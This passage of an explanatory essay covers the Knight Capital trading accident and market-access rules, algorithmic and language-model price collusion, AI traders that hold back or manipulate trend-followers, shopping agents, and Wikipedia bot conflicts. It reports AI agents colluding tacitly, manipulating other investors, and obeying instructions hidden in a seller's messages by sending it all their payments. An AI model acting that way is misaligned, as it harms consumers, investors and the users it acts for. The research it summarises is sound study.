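John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, defends the staff in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He argues that almost any outage turns out afterwards to have had warning signs that people missed, and that engineers everywhere receive alerts they take for normal noise. He asks whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000, instead of 97. It probably would, but the number 97 is striking only to someone who already knows what the emails meant.

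Even so, the emails gave staff more time to act than they had later. If someone had opened the first email at 8:01 and taken 45 minutes to fix the problem, they would have finished at 8:46, well before the market opened.

### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, but the trading started more slowly. Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues found that volume in all NYSE stocks was 12% above its average for the previous week in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the normal level. Stopping early would therefore have cost less than this average implies.

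Stopping the trading depended on people, though. The exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Senior staff at Knight could see a large position building up in an account that collected trades the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each came from. If a good engineer had needed ten minutes to read the logs, find the faulty server and persuade a manager, Knight would have lost $102 million in that time at the average rate of loss.

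Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because the new code had kept Power Peg from running on those servers. With the old code on all eight servers, flagged orders triggered Power Peg on any of them. If the servers had been sharing these orders equally, removing the new code raised the share that triggered Power Peg from one eighth to all of them. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal, so it is unclear whether this explains the peak at 9:58.

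The repair was a sensible guess. Allspaw points out that engineers who see problems after installing new software usually go back to the last version that worked. But Knight's previous version had worked only because no order carried the flag.

A kill switch would have spared the staff from guessing. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues that most firms had one, and David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, said that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised him. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an engineer's admittedly second- or third-hand account, reports that Knight used such a switch at 10:15. If so, Knight had the switch all along but no rule for when to use it. The SEC found that the firm had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

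Pressing the switch also causes disruption. Knight handled orders for many other brokers, and disconnecting the router would have left those brokers' customers waiting. A manager may also hesitate because anyone who halts trading over a false alarm has to explain the decision the same day. An automatic limit avoids this hesitation because someone sets it in advance, when there is no emergency.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades but had not connected it to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have tripped almost immediately. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a profit-and-loss limit.

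### The Market Access Rule

US law already required an automatic limit. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, and most of it applied from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, includes an example that resembles what later happened at Knight. In it, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

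The rule therefore puts the main checks before an order leaves the firm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Other controls must block trades that would break regulations and keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

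These checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that another registered broker can carry out better. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code without passing through any of the broker's checks. A broker is responsible for all trading under its code, including orders from a customer's program that the broker did not write and may never have seen.

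The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight fell short on each of these requirements, according to the SEC.

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on what left it |
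| Keep a written description of the controls | A description still incomplete, and in places wrong, in summer 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate saying only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it was probably the most useful missing check, and the simplest. Without any information about Power Peg or flags, such a check can detect that a customer's order for a few hundred shares has produced thousands of trades.

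Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, about as much as the router lost every 44 seconds, on average, on 1 August 2012. After the 2011 accident, Knight fixed the desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

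Knight paid $12 million for these failures and for breaking the rules on short sales during the 45 minutes, when it lost that much about every 70 seconds on average. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was its first case under the market access rule.

### Blame and explanation

Allspaw objects mainly to people reading the SEC's order as a post-incident report. He argues that the order compares what Knight did with what the rules required, so it cannot explain why the staff's decisions made sense to them at the time. For instance, it omits how confident the engineers were in the router and why. He adds that words such as "reasonably designed" encourage readers to judge the controls by the outcome, since Knight's controls would have looked adequate the day before. Electronic trading has only the SEC, whereas aviation has separate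 bodies to enforce the rules and to investigate accidents.

He is right about the explanation but less convincing about the verdict. The rule required a capital limit that could block orders, and Knight lacked one on 31 July as well as on 1 August. Anyone could have established this before the accident.

The certificate supports his case better. Knight's chief executive signed it in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. They all believed the firm complied, and the incorrect wording was an honest drafting error. A signature makes clear who is responsible, but the people who signed knew no more about the eighth server than anyone else.

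### What the rule achieves and where it stops

The Market Access Rule did not require the SEC to show that anyone at Knight wanted the trades or even knew about the old code. The SEC found that Knight had broken the law "willfully", which in US securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule. Knight was held responsible for its program regardless of what the program's makers intended, which gives every broker a clearer reason to look for faults in its own programs than anyone had after the Flash Crash.

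The incentive works imperfectly. Cadwalader's *Broker-Dealer Settles NYSE Arca And Nasdaq Charges Of Market Access Rule Violations* (2022) describes a broker that paid $960,000 to settle charges that its controls were weak between 2017 and 2021. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exempt certain types of order from the price checks, or rely on separate controls without considering them together. Penalties also do not compensate anyone outside the firm. Some investors got worse prices on 1 August because of Knight's trades, but Knight's $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury.

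The rules leave a larger gap when several firms are involved and all of them comply. Suppose every firm's system rejects sell orders priced more than 5% below the current market. One program sells at 1% below the last price, a second responds to the fall by selling 1% lower again, and so on. After 20 such sales the price is down 18%, although no order was more than 1% from the market. Each firm may also be well within its capital limit, which applies only to its own exposure, so the SEC could inspect every firm and find no violation.

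The SEC cited the Flash Crash when it adopted the rule, as an example of how fast trouble can spread. But the rule covers securities, and the large sell order of 6 May 2010 was for stock-index futures, which a different regulator oversees. A check on outgoing orders also cannot keep a firm buying once its programs have paused, as many did in 2010. A kill switch would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars, but if many firms use one in the same minute, the market can run short of buyers.

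## Pricing and trading programs that learn to avoid competing

In April 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print genetics book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping, according to Eisen's account, quoted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011).

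Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April and worked out that each seller was using a simple program. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), relaying CNN, reports that profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged 1.27059 times profnath's. If bordeebook starts at P, profnath moves to 0.9983P and bordeebook then moves to 1.27059 × 0.9983P, or about 1.268P. Each round raises bordeebook's price by about 27%, so after n rounds it is P × 1.268ⁿ.

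When profnath's copy cost $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule priced its own copy at about $2.2 million. That price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, 10.78 times as much, which is the increase that ten rounds of the two rules produce. The rise took ten days, which suggests that the programs updated about once a day.

Profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). But nobody had changed the rules, and by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19. At one round a day, it would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to climb from $134.97 back to the peak.

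Each rule was reasonable by itself. A seller who has the book wants to be slightly cheaper than the competition. According to AskWoody, Eisen guessed that the higher-priced seller did not have a copy and planned to buy one from the other seller if an order came in, with the extra 27% covering its costs. The feedback loop did no real damage because nobody would pay $23 million for the book. A program that overcharges by 10% is more worrying, since customers may pay without noticing.

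The booksellers' programs could only multiply prices. Other pricing programs change their own rules based on which prices have earned the most. Economists have spent much of the past decade studying whether such programs learn that competing lowers profits.

### Q-learning

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. The programs used Q-learning, an old and fairly simple method of learning by trial and error.

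A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a number, Q, which estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. Later profits count for less, by a factor δ for each period of delay. After every action the program updates one cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the next row)

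The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 5. The program earns a profit of 0.3 and arrives in a row whose highest value is 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7), or 5.15, so the program now rates the action slightly higher. Early on, the program picks actions at random to fill in the table. Later, it experiments less and mostly takes the action with the highest Q.

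In the experiment's simulated market, two firms each sell one product that costs 1 to make. In each period, they simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. Each program keeps only the last pair of prices in memory, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Firm 1 sells to a fraction x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1) of the potential customers, where x = e^(4(2 − p)) for a firm charging p. If firm 1 raises its price, some of its customers move to firm 2 and others buy nothing.

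The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per firm per period after the programs finish learning. The competitive profit πN is what a firm earns at the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price. The monopoly profit πM is what each firm earns if both charge the prices that maximise their joint profit. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, with a profit of about 0.223 per firm, and a monopoly price of about 1.92, with a profit of about 0.337 per firm.

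The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the version they studied most closely, it was 85%, which means a profit of about 0.32 per firm, about 44% more than under competition. No one had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

### What happens after a price cut

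High profits alone do not prove collusion, which economists usually define as a scheme in which firms reward each other for high prices and punish price cuts, making cuts unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' strategies had stabilized, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow the strategies they had learned.

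When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the cheating firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the first cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. This is good evidence of punishment, because programs that were merely drifting back to their usual prices would not be expected to go lower first.

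### Three objections to the experiment

With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes and over 2,300 years if they change once a day. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before the end, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing programs that had learned with different partners. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had found its own way of coordinating, but then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. A tenth of eight years is still almost ten months, so the reply only partly answers the objection that Q-learning is too slow for shops. It is more convincing for financial markets, where programs act many times a second.

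High prices may also result from programs learning badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs kept their output low, and hence their prices high, even when they had no memory. A program that cannot remember a price cut cannot punish it, so those high prices looked more like a mistake than a strategy. Calvano and colleagues ran the same check in their own market and found that programs without memory, or with little concern for future profits, priced nearly competitively. In the main version, about half the sessions ended with each program choosing its best possible reply to the other, and the rest usually came close. This is strong evidence that the high prices in this market were a learned strategy, though those in other simulations may have a different cause.

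The third objection is that the result depends on the set-up. Calvano and colleagues changed the market in various ways and measured the following profit gains.

| Version of the market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Main version | 85% |
| Demand varies at random, slightly | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| A second firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
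| Four firms | 56% |
| Future profits count for little (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last figure is close to the competitive level, because the allowed prices do not include the exact competitive price and the next one up gives a Δ of about 12%. The other figures are lower than in the main version but still substantial. The researchers made these changes one at a time, but a real market may have four firms, random demand and new entrants all at once. They also note that they mostly matched programs of the same kind, which may coordinate more easily. Other economists have found that the details of the learning method matter a good deal, such as whether the program starts with the information that a higher price means fewer sales.

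### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show whether any of this happens in real markets. The main real-world evidence is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Germany requires stations to report their prices to a public database, so both researchers and rivals' programs can follow them closely. Pricing software that uses AI became widely available there in 2017.

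Stations do not announce that they have bought such software. In an article with the same main title (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*), two of the researchers explain how they identified the stations that had. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures jumped within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits what the software companies were advertising at the time.

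Better-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more anyway, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. So the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign of whether head office was encouraging it. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its cost, by about 15%. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, that is an extra 1.2 cents.

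The effect on margins depended on local competition. Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. The published figures are higher than those in a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues that people still quote, which gave increases of 9% on average and 28% where every station adopted.

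Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors, so the finding points to weaker competition. After adoption, stations in markets where every station had adopted the software were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. This resembles the punishment in Calvano's simulation. The study cannot establish which software each station used. Two neighbours may have had programs that learned separately, or they may have bought the same product from a company that saw both stations' data, and a regulator would want to treat those cases differently.

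### Language models that set prices

An AI agent's language model is already trained, so the agent does not start with an empty table, and most of the objection about learning time no longer applies. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put such agents into essentially the same two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues used.

Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers picked because it did best at setting prices for a monopolist. In each of 300 periods, it received the cost of its product, all prices from up to 100 previous periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself the period before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program.

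Prices and profits rose above the competitive level in this market too. At one price a day, 300 periods take about ten months, compared with the 2,300 years Q-learning needs.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Across 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also confirmed that lower prices sell more. The second version therefore gave them no new information, and it probably had its effect by making that fact more prominent. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without intending collusion.

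Fish and colleagues then searched the agents' notes for reasons behind their pricing. Most of the sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one, and agents with the first version of the instructions wrote more of them. These sentences were rare, 239 out of 88,419, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers therefore went back to early points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and restarted the simulation from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars is thus at least part of the cause of the high prices, although nobody knows what in the model's training produced it.

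Some runs ended with prices above the monopoly level, where both firms would have earned more by charging less. No clever strategy explains that, so bad learning probably still plays some part. But the main finding seems sturdy, because it held when demand varied, when the firms differed, when they used different kinds of pricing program, and when the researchers switched to the much newer GPT-5.2. According to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The experiments cannot show whether prices have risen as a result.

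Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models each came to specialise in some of the products, without communicating directly.

### AI traders that hold back

In financial markets, programs can collude by trading less. Suppose a few traders know a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy quickly, the price jumps to the true value and they lose their advantage. They each make more money if they all buy slowly, because the price stays low for longer, but each could make still more by buying a little faster than the others.

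In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such traders with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs traded cautiously and kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. They did so in two ways, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

When there is little random trading in the market, the price shows whether a trader has traded too aggressively. The programs hold back as long as the price looks normal, and trade aggressively for a while if it doesn't. The threat of this response deters each program from competing harder, much as the threat of a price cut did in the experiment with the two firms.

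When there is a lot of random trading, the price reveals too little for threats to work, but the programs still avoid trading aggressively. An aggressive trade sometimes loses a lot of money by chance. The program then gives aggressive trading a low score and stops trying it, so it never corrects the score. Every program makes this mistake, and all of them profit from it. Critics suspected this kind of bad learning in pricing experiments, but here it is stable and keeps profits high, and a firm that looked only at its profits would have no reason to replace the program.

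Other investors lose in either case. It becomes harder to trade without moving the price, and prices carry less information about what shares are worth.

In a Bloomberg column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He counts 322 uses of it and its variants in 44 pages and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a fair point about ordinary English, and it is particularly strong against the second mechanism, which doesn't even involve a threat. But the harm to other investors does not depend on the name. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a simulation. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues for revisions, so experts were still checking the work.

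### AI traders that plan ahead

A newer paper from the same research, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a more aggressive way for traders to profit together. Its traders plan, meaning they consider how a trade now will change the market they face later. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price but have limited money.

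Say a share is worth $100. The planning traders buy together and lift the price to $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $110. The planning traders then sell to them at a profit, and the trend-followers lose money when the price falls back to $100. The strategy also works in reverse, with the planning traders selling first and buying back after others have panicked and sold. The planning traders must coordinate, because one who sells too soon can end the rise before the others have sold. According to Goldstein's summary, the AI traders learn this coordination themselves.

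Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), an article of 13 October from the business school where Dou and Goldstein work, describes the research as showing how AI speculators "could" manipulate such investors. The research uses a model, and nobody has caught real trading agents doing this. If real agents did, they might not need human trend-followers. In the simulations of AI wealth managers and AI traders described earlier, many agents sold because prices had fallen, which makes them positive-feedback investors too. A group of planning agents could profit from setting off the kind of selling that Kohli wants to dampen.

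### Agents that shop

Buyers could use agents too. An agent that compares every offer in seconds should make it harder for sellers to overcharge, however they set their prices.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested such agents in November 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulated market. They had 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents. A customer agent might have to order particular dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

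With good search results, the best models came close to the best possible deals. But all the models tended to accept the first decent offer, and a business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. When the list of search results was longer, most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and customers often ended up with worse deals.

When a dishonest business hid instructions in its messages, agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent it all their payments, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test. Those attacks are deliberate misuse, and newer models may well resist them better. But agents tend to take the first offer even when no one is attacking them, which is arguably the more important finding for competition. If every buyer's agent does this, sellers will spend their money on speed and have little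 reason to cut prices.

*Institutional AI* reports a 2026 study by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers learn separately to exploit the biases of customers' agents, and their strategies reinforce each other. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because the parties are at different levels of the market and never agree on anything.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts take this to require an agreement, so a firm may charge a high price, or watch a rival's prices and match them, as long as it decides to do so by itself.

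Sellers who agree to fix prices break the law even if they use a program to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. He had written code to carry out their agreement. The firms in Calvano's experiment made no such agreement, so they would not have committed this crime. The Market Access Rule makes a broker responsible for its program's orders, whatever anyone intended, but competition law has no similar rule for prices. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that in most countries a firm could adopt pricing software on its own without breaking the law, even if the software then learned to collude.

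American plaintiffs have therefore mostly sued suppliers of shared software. They argue that when competitors all give their data to one company and follow its advice, the company connects them as a hub connects the spokes of a wheel. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 such lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and described a similar lawsuit against hotels in Las Vegas.

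In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected the hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, holding that hotels do not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same pricing software. The software did not pass one hotel's confidential information to another. RealPage's product did use landlords' private data, and in November 2025 the company agreed to settle a US Justice Department case without admitting wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train it must be at least 12 months old.

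Two states have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, even if the software uses public data. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier for lawsuits to get past the first stage, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts suggesting that the defendants did not act independently.

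Two shops whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's public prices might fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm. But without conspiracy or coercion they would not break the law, even if their prices were as high as those in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal enforcement, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was talking about whether a company has a serious compliance programme, and did not claim that a high price set by a model is a crime.

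Several economists would prefer to regulate the pricing rule itself. Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency can demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which it can't do with a sales manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing some programs before firms use them and flagging any that retaliate against a price cut. A language model has no pricing rule in its code to read, so testing its behaviour is about the only option, and changing one sentence of its instructions may change the result.

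Deciding what counts as retaliation is harder. A petrol station that immediately matches its neighbour's price cut may be punishing the neighbour or competing for the same drivers, and on that day the two look identical. A tester would have to establish whether the threat of matching keeps prices high in the long run. That means comparing them with a competitive price, which nobody can observe directly outside a simulation.

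In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, suggested two possible legal changes if evidence emerged that algorithms were spreading collusion. Firms accused of collusion might have to prove that their software had not contributed to it, and the law might also be extended to the companies that supplied the software. Assad and colleagues have since found some evidence of this kind at German petrol stations.

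## Bots on Wikipedia and AI agents on open platforms

Researchers have disagreed about how often Wikipedia's editing programs, called bots, fight one another. When one bot undoes another's edit, the two may be in conflict, or both may be doing routine maintenance. The petrol stations' behaviour also had two possible explanations, but in this case outsiders can investigate, because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit.

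Bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014. They repair links, check spelling, remove vandalism, look for copyright violations and greet newcomers. In some small editions they make more than half of the edits, mostly by adding links.

The argument is about reverts, in which a human or bot editor restores an earlier version of a page, undoing all changes made since.

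### Counting reverts

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often bots reverted one another in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from the site's launch in 2001 until 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. They computed a hash, a short code that identifies a text, for every version of every article. When a new version had the same hash as an older one, someone had restored the older one. The researchers counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first change after the restored version.

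Over the whole period, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

These averages are far higher for bots than for people because bots edit far more. On English Wikipedia, about 2 in every 1,000 bot edits reverted another bot, while 79 in every 1,000 human edits reverted another person. The gap between the German and Portuguese editions mostly disappears when measured this way, at 4 and 6 reverts of other bots per 1,000 bot edits.

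Reverts were more often mutual between bots than between people. Among pairs with at least one revert between them, both editors had reverted each other in 46% of pairs of English Wikipedia bots, compared with 9% of pairs of people. For longer exchanges, the researchers measured imbalance as |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of times each editor reverted the other. If one bot reverts another 12 times and is reverted 10 times in return, the imbalance is 2/22, or 0.09. If only one of them reverts, the imbalance is 1. Most pairs of people were at or near 1, while many pairs of bots were much lower.

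Bots were also slower to revert each other than people were. The typical gap between successive reverts was about a month for bots, while for people it was two minutes, a day or a year. Bots work through articles systematically and return to each one only occasionally, so an exchange of reverts between two bots could last for years.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement". They suggested that this happens because people write and run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. In 2013 a central database called Wikidata began to take over those links, and the researchers believed that the conflict had since ended.

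### One redirect and two readings

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the work in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One of their examples is the article on Japan–United States relations.

Wikipedia uses redirects, which are pages with no content that send the reader to the right article. When someone renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect to the new one. If someone renames the article again, the oldest title leads to a page that is itself a redirect. Editors want to avoid these double redirects, and several bots fix them by pointing the oldest title straight at the article.

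In this case, people disagreed about whether the title should have a hyphen (A), a longer dash (B), or a dash with spaces around it (C).

| Date | What happened | Where A redirects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | A person renames the article from A to B | B |
| 15 February 2009 | A second person renames it from B to C | B (a double redirect) |
| Under five hours later | Xqbot fixes the double redirect | C |
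| 15 September 2009 | A third person renames it from C back to B | C (a double redirect) |
| Soon afterwards | DarknessBot fixes the double redirect | B |

DarknessBot's version of page A is identical to the July 2008 version, so the hashes match and the log records this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. DarknessBot also made 24 similar reverts within a few minutes on the article's other redirect pages.

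One bot pointed page A at C and another pointed it back at B. Both were running the same code, and each did what its operator and Wikipedia's editors wanted. The edits look like a dispute to anyone who reads only the history of page A, because the renaming that explains them happened on a different page. Any disagreement was between people, and even they may have just been following a style guide that had changed in the meantime.

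### How much conflict was left

Geiger and Halfaker studied seven language editions of Wikipedia, using data through the end of 2016. They found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles and tried several ways to distinguish conflict from maintenance.

Reverts between bots were mostly slow and one-sided, whereas bots in a real fight should undo each other's work soon and repeatedly. The median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old (138 days on English Wikipedia). In 94% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article.

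This figure is compatible with the high rate of replies in the first study because the two measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles. Two bots that fix redirects on thousands of pages will each overwrite some of the other's old edits as people rename articles, so they can appear to be in conflict for years without contesting a single page.

The researchers then read individual cases and found more than 60 patterns in the edit summaries, the short notes that bots leave with each change. They used these patterns to sort the reverts in bulk and checked random samples of each type. Updates to redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Others were part of a routine. For instance, when an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock expires.

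In the largest case, in March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. These edits look harmful in the log, but Addbot was removing language links that Wikidata had made redundant, with approval from the editors of each language edition it worked on.

At most 4% of the reverts were real conflict. A stricter estimate, limited to repeated reverts within 180 days that had no innocent explanation, was 3,007 cases, or about 0.5%.

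One weakness of this work is that edit summaries describe what a developer meant the bot to do, which is not always what it did. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they knew how to read the logs but may have been inclined to think well of its bots. They published their code and data, so others can check the classification. Their evidence on how often bots conflict is clearly better than the earlier evidence. Yet *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still follows the older interpretation, attributing reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions.

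Well-meant bots can undo each other's edits for a long time, as the first study reported. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's name. FrescoBot shortened these links whenever it ran, every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form the next day. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 back-and-forth reverts, before anyone noticed. The interaction failure was harmless because readers saw the same link either way.

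A faster edit conflict in July 2016 began with a bug. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references with dead links but deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Throughout, CyberBot II labeled its edits as rescuing sources. After several editors complained, its developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

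### How Wikipedia governs its bots

Since 2004, a committee of volunteers called the Bot Approvals Group has decided which bots may edit English Wikipedia. An operator applies for permission for a bot to do one task, and anyone may comment on the application. Wikipedia's bot policy requires the operator to show that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste resources, and performs only tasks that editors agree on. The operator must state whether the bot runs automatically, and how often. Each new task needs its own approval, and Addbot's application to remove language links was its 32nd.

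Most new Wikipedia bots first make a short trial run. In a 2008 discussion on the bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), one editor complained of waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another replied that trials usually stop at 50 or 100 edits, so the damage stays small however fast the bot edits.

After approval, bots must usually wait 10 seconds between edits, or 5 seconds if they fight vandalism. This limits an ordinary bot to 360 edits an hour, which gives people some time to react, but a bot that goes wrong overnight could still make thousands of bad edits. The policy therefore also lets any administrator block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017. Each bot has its own account, linked to a named operator, who can lose approval for the bot by ignoring complaints.

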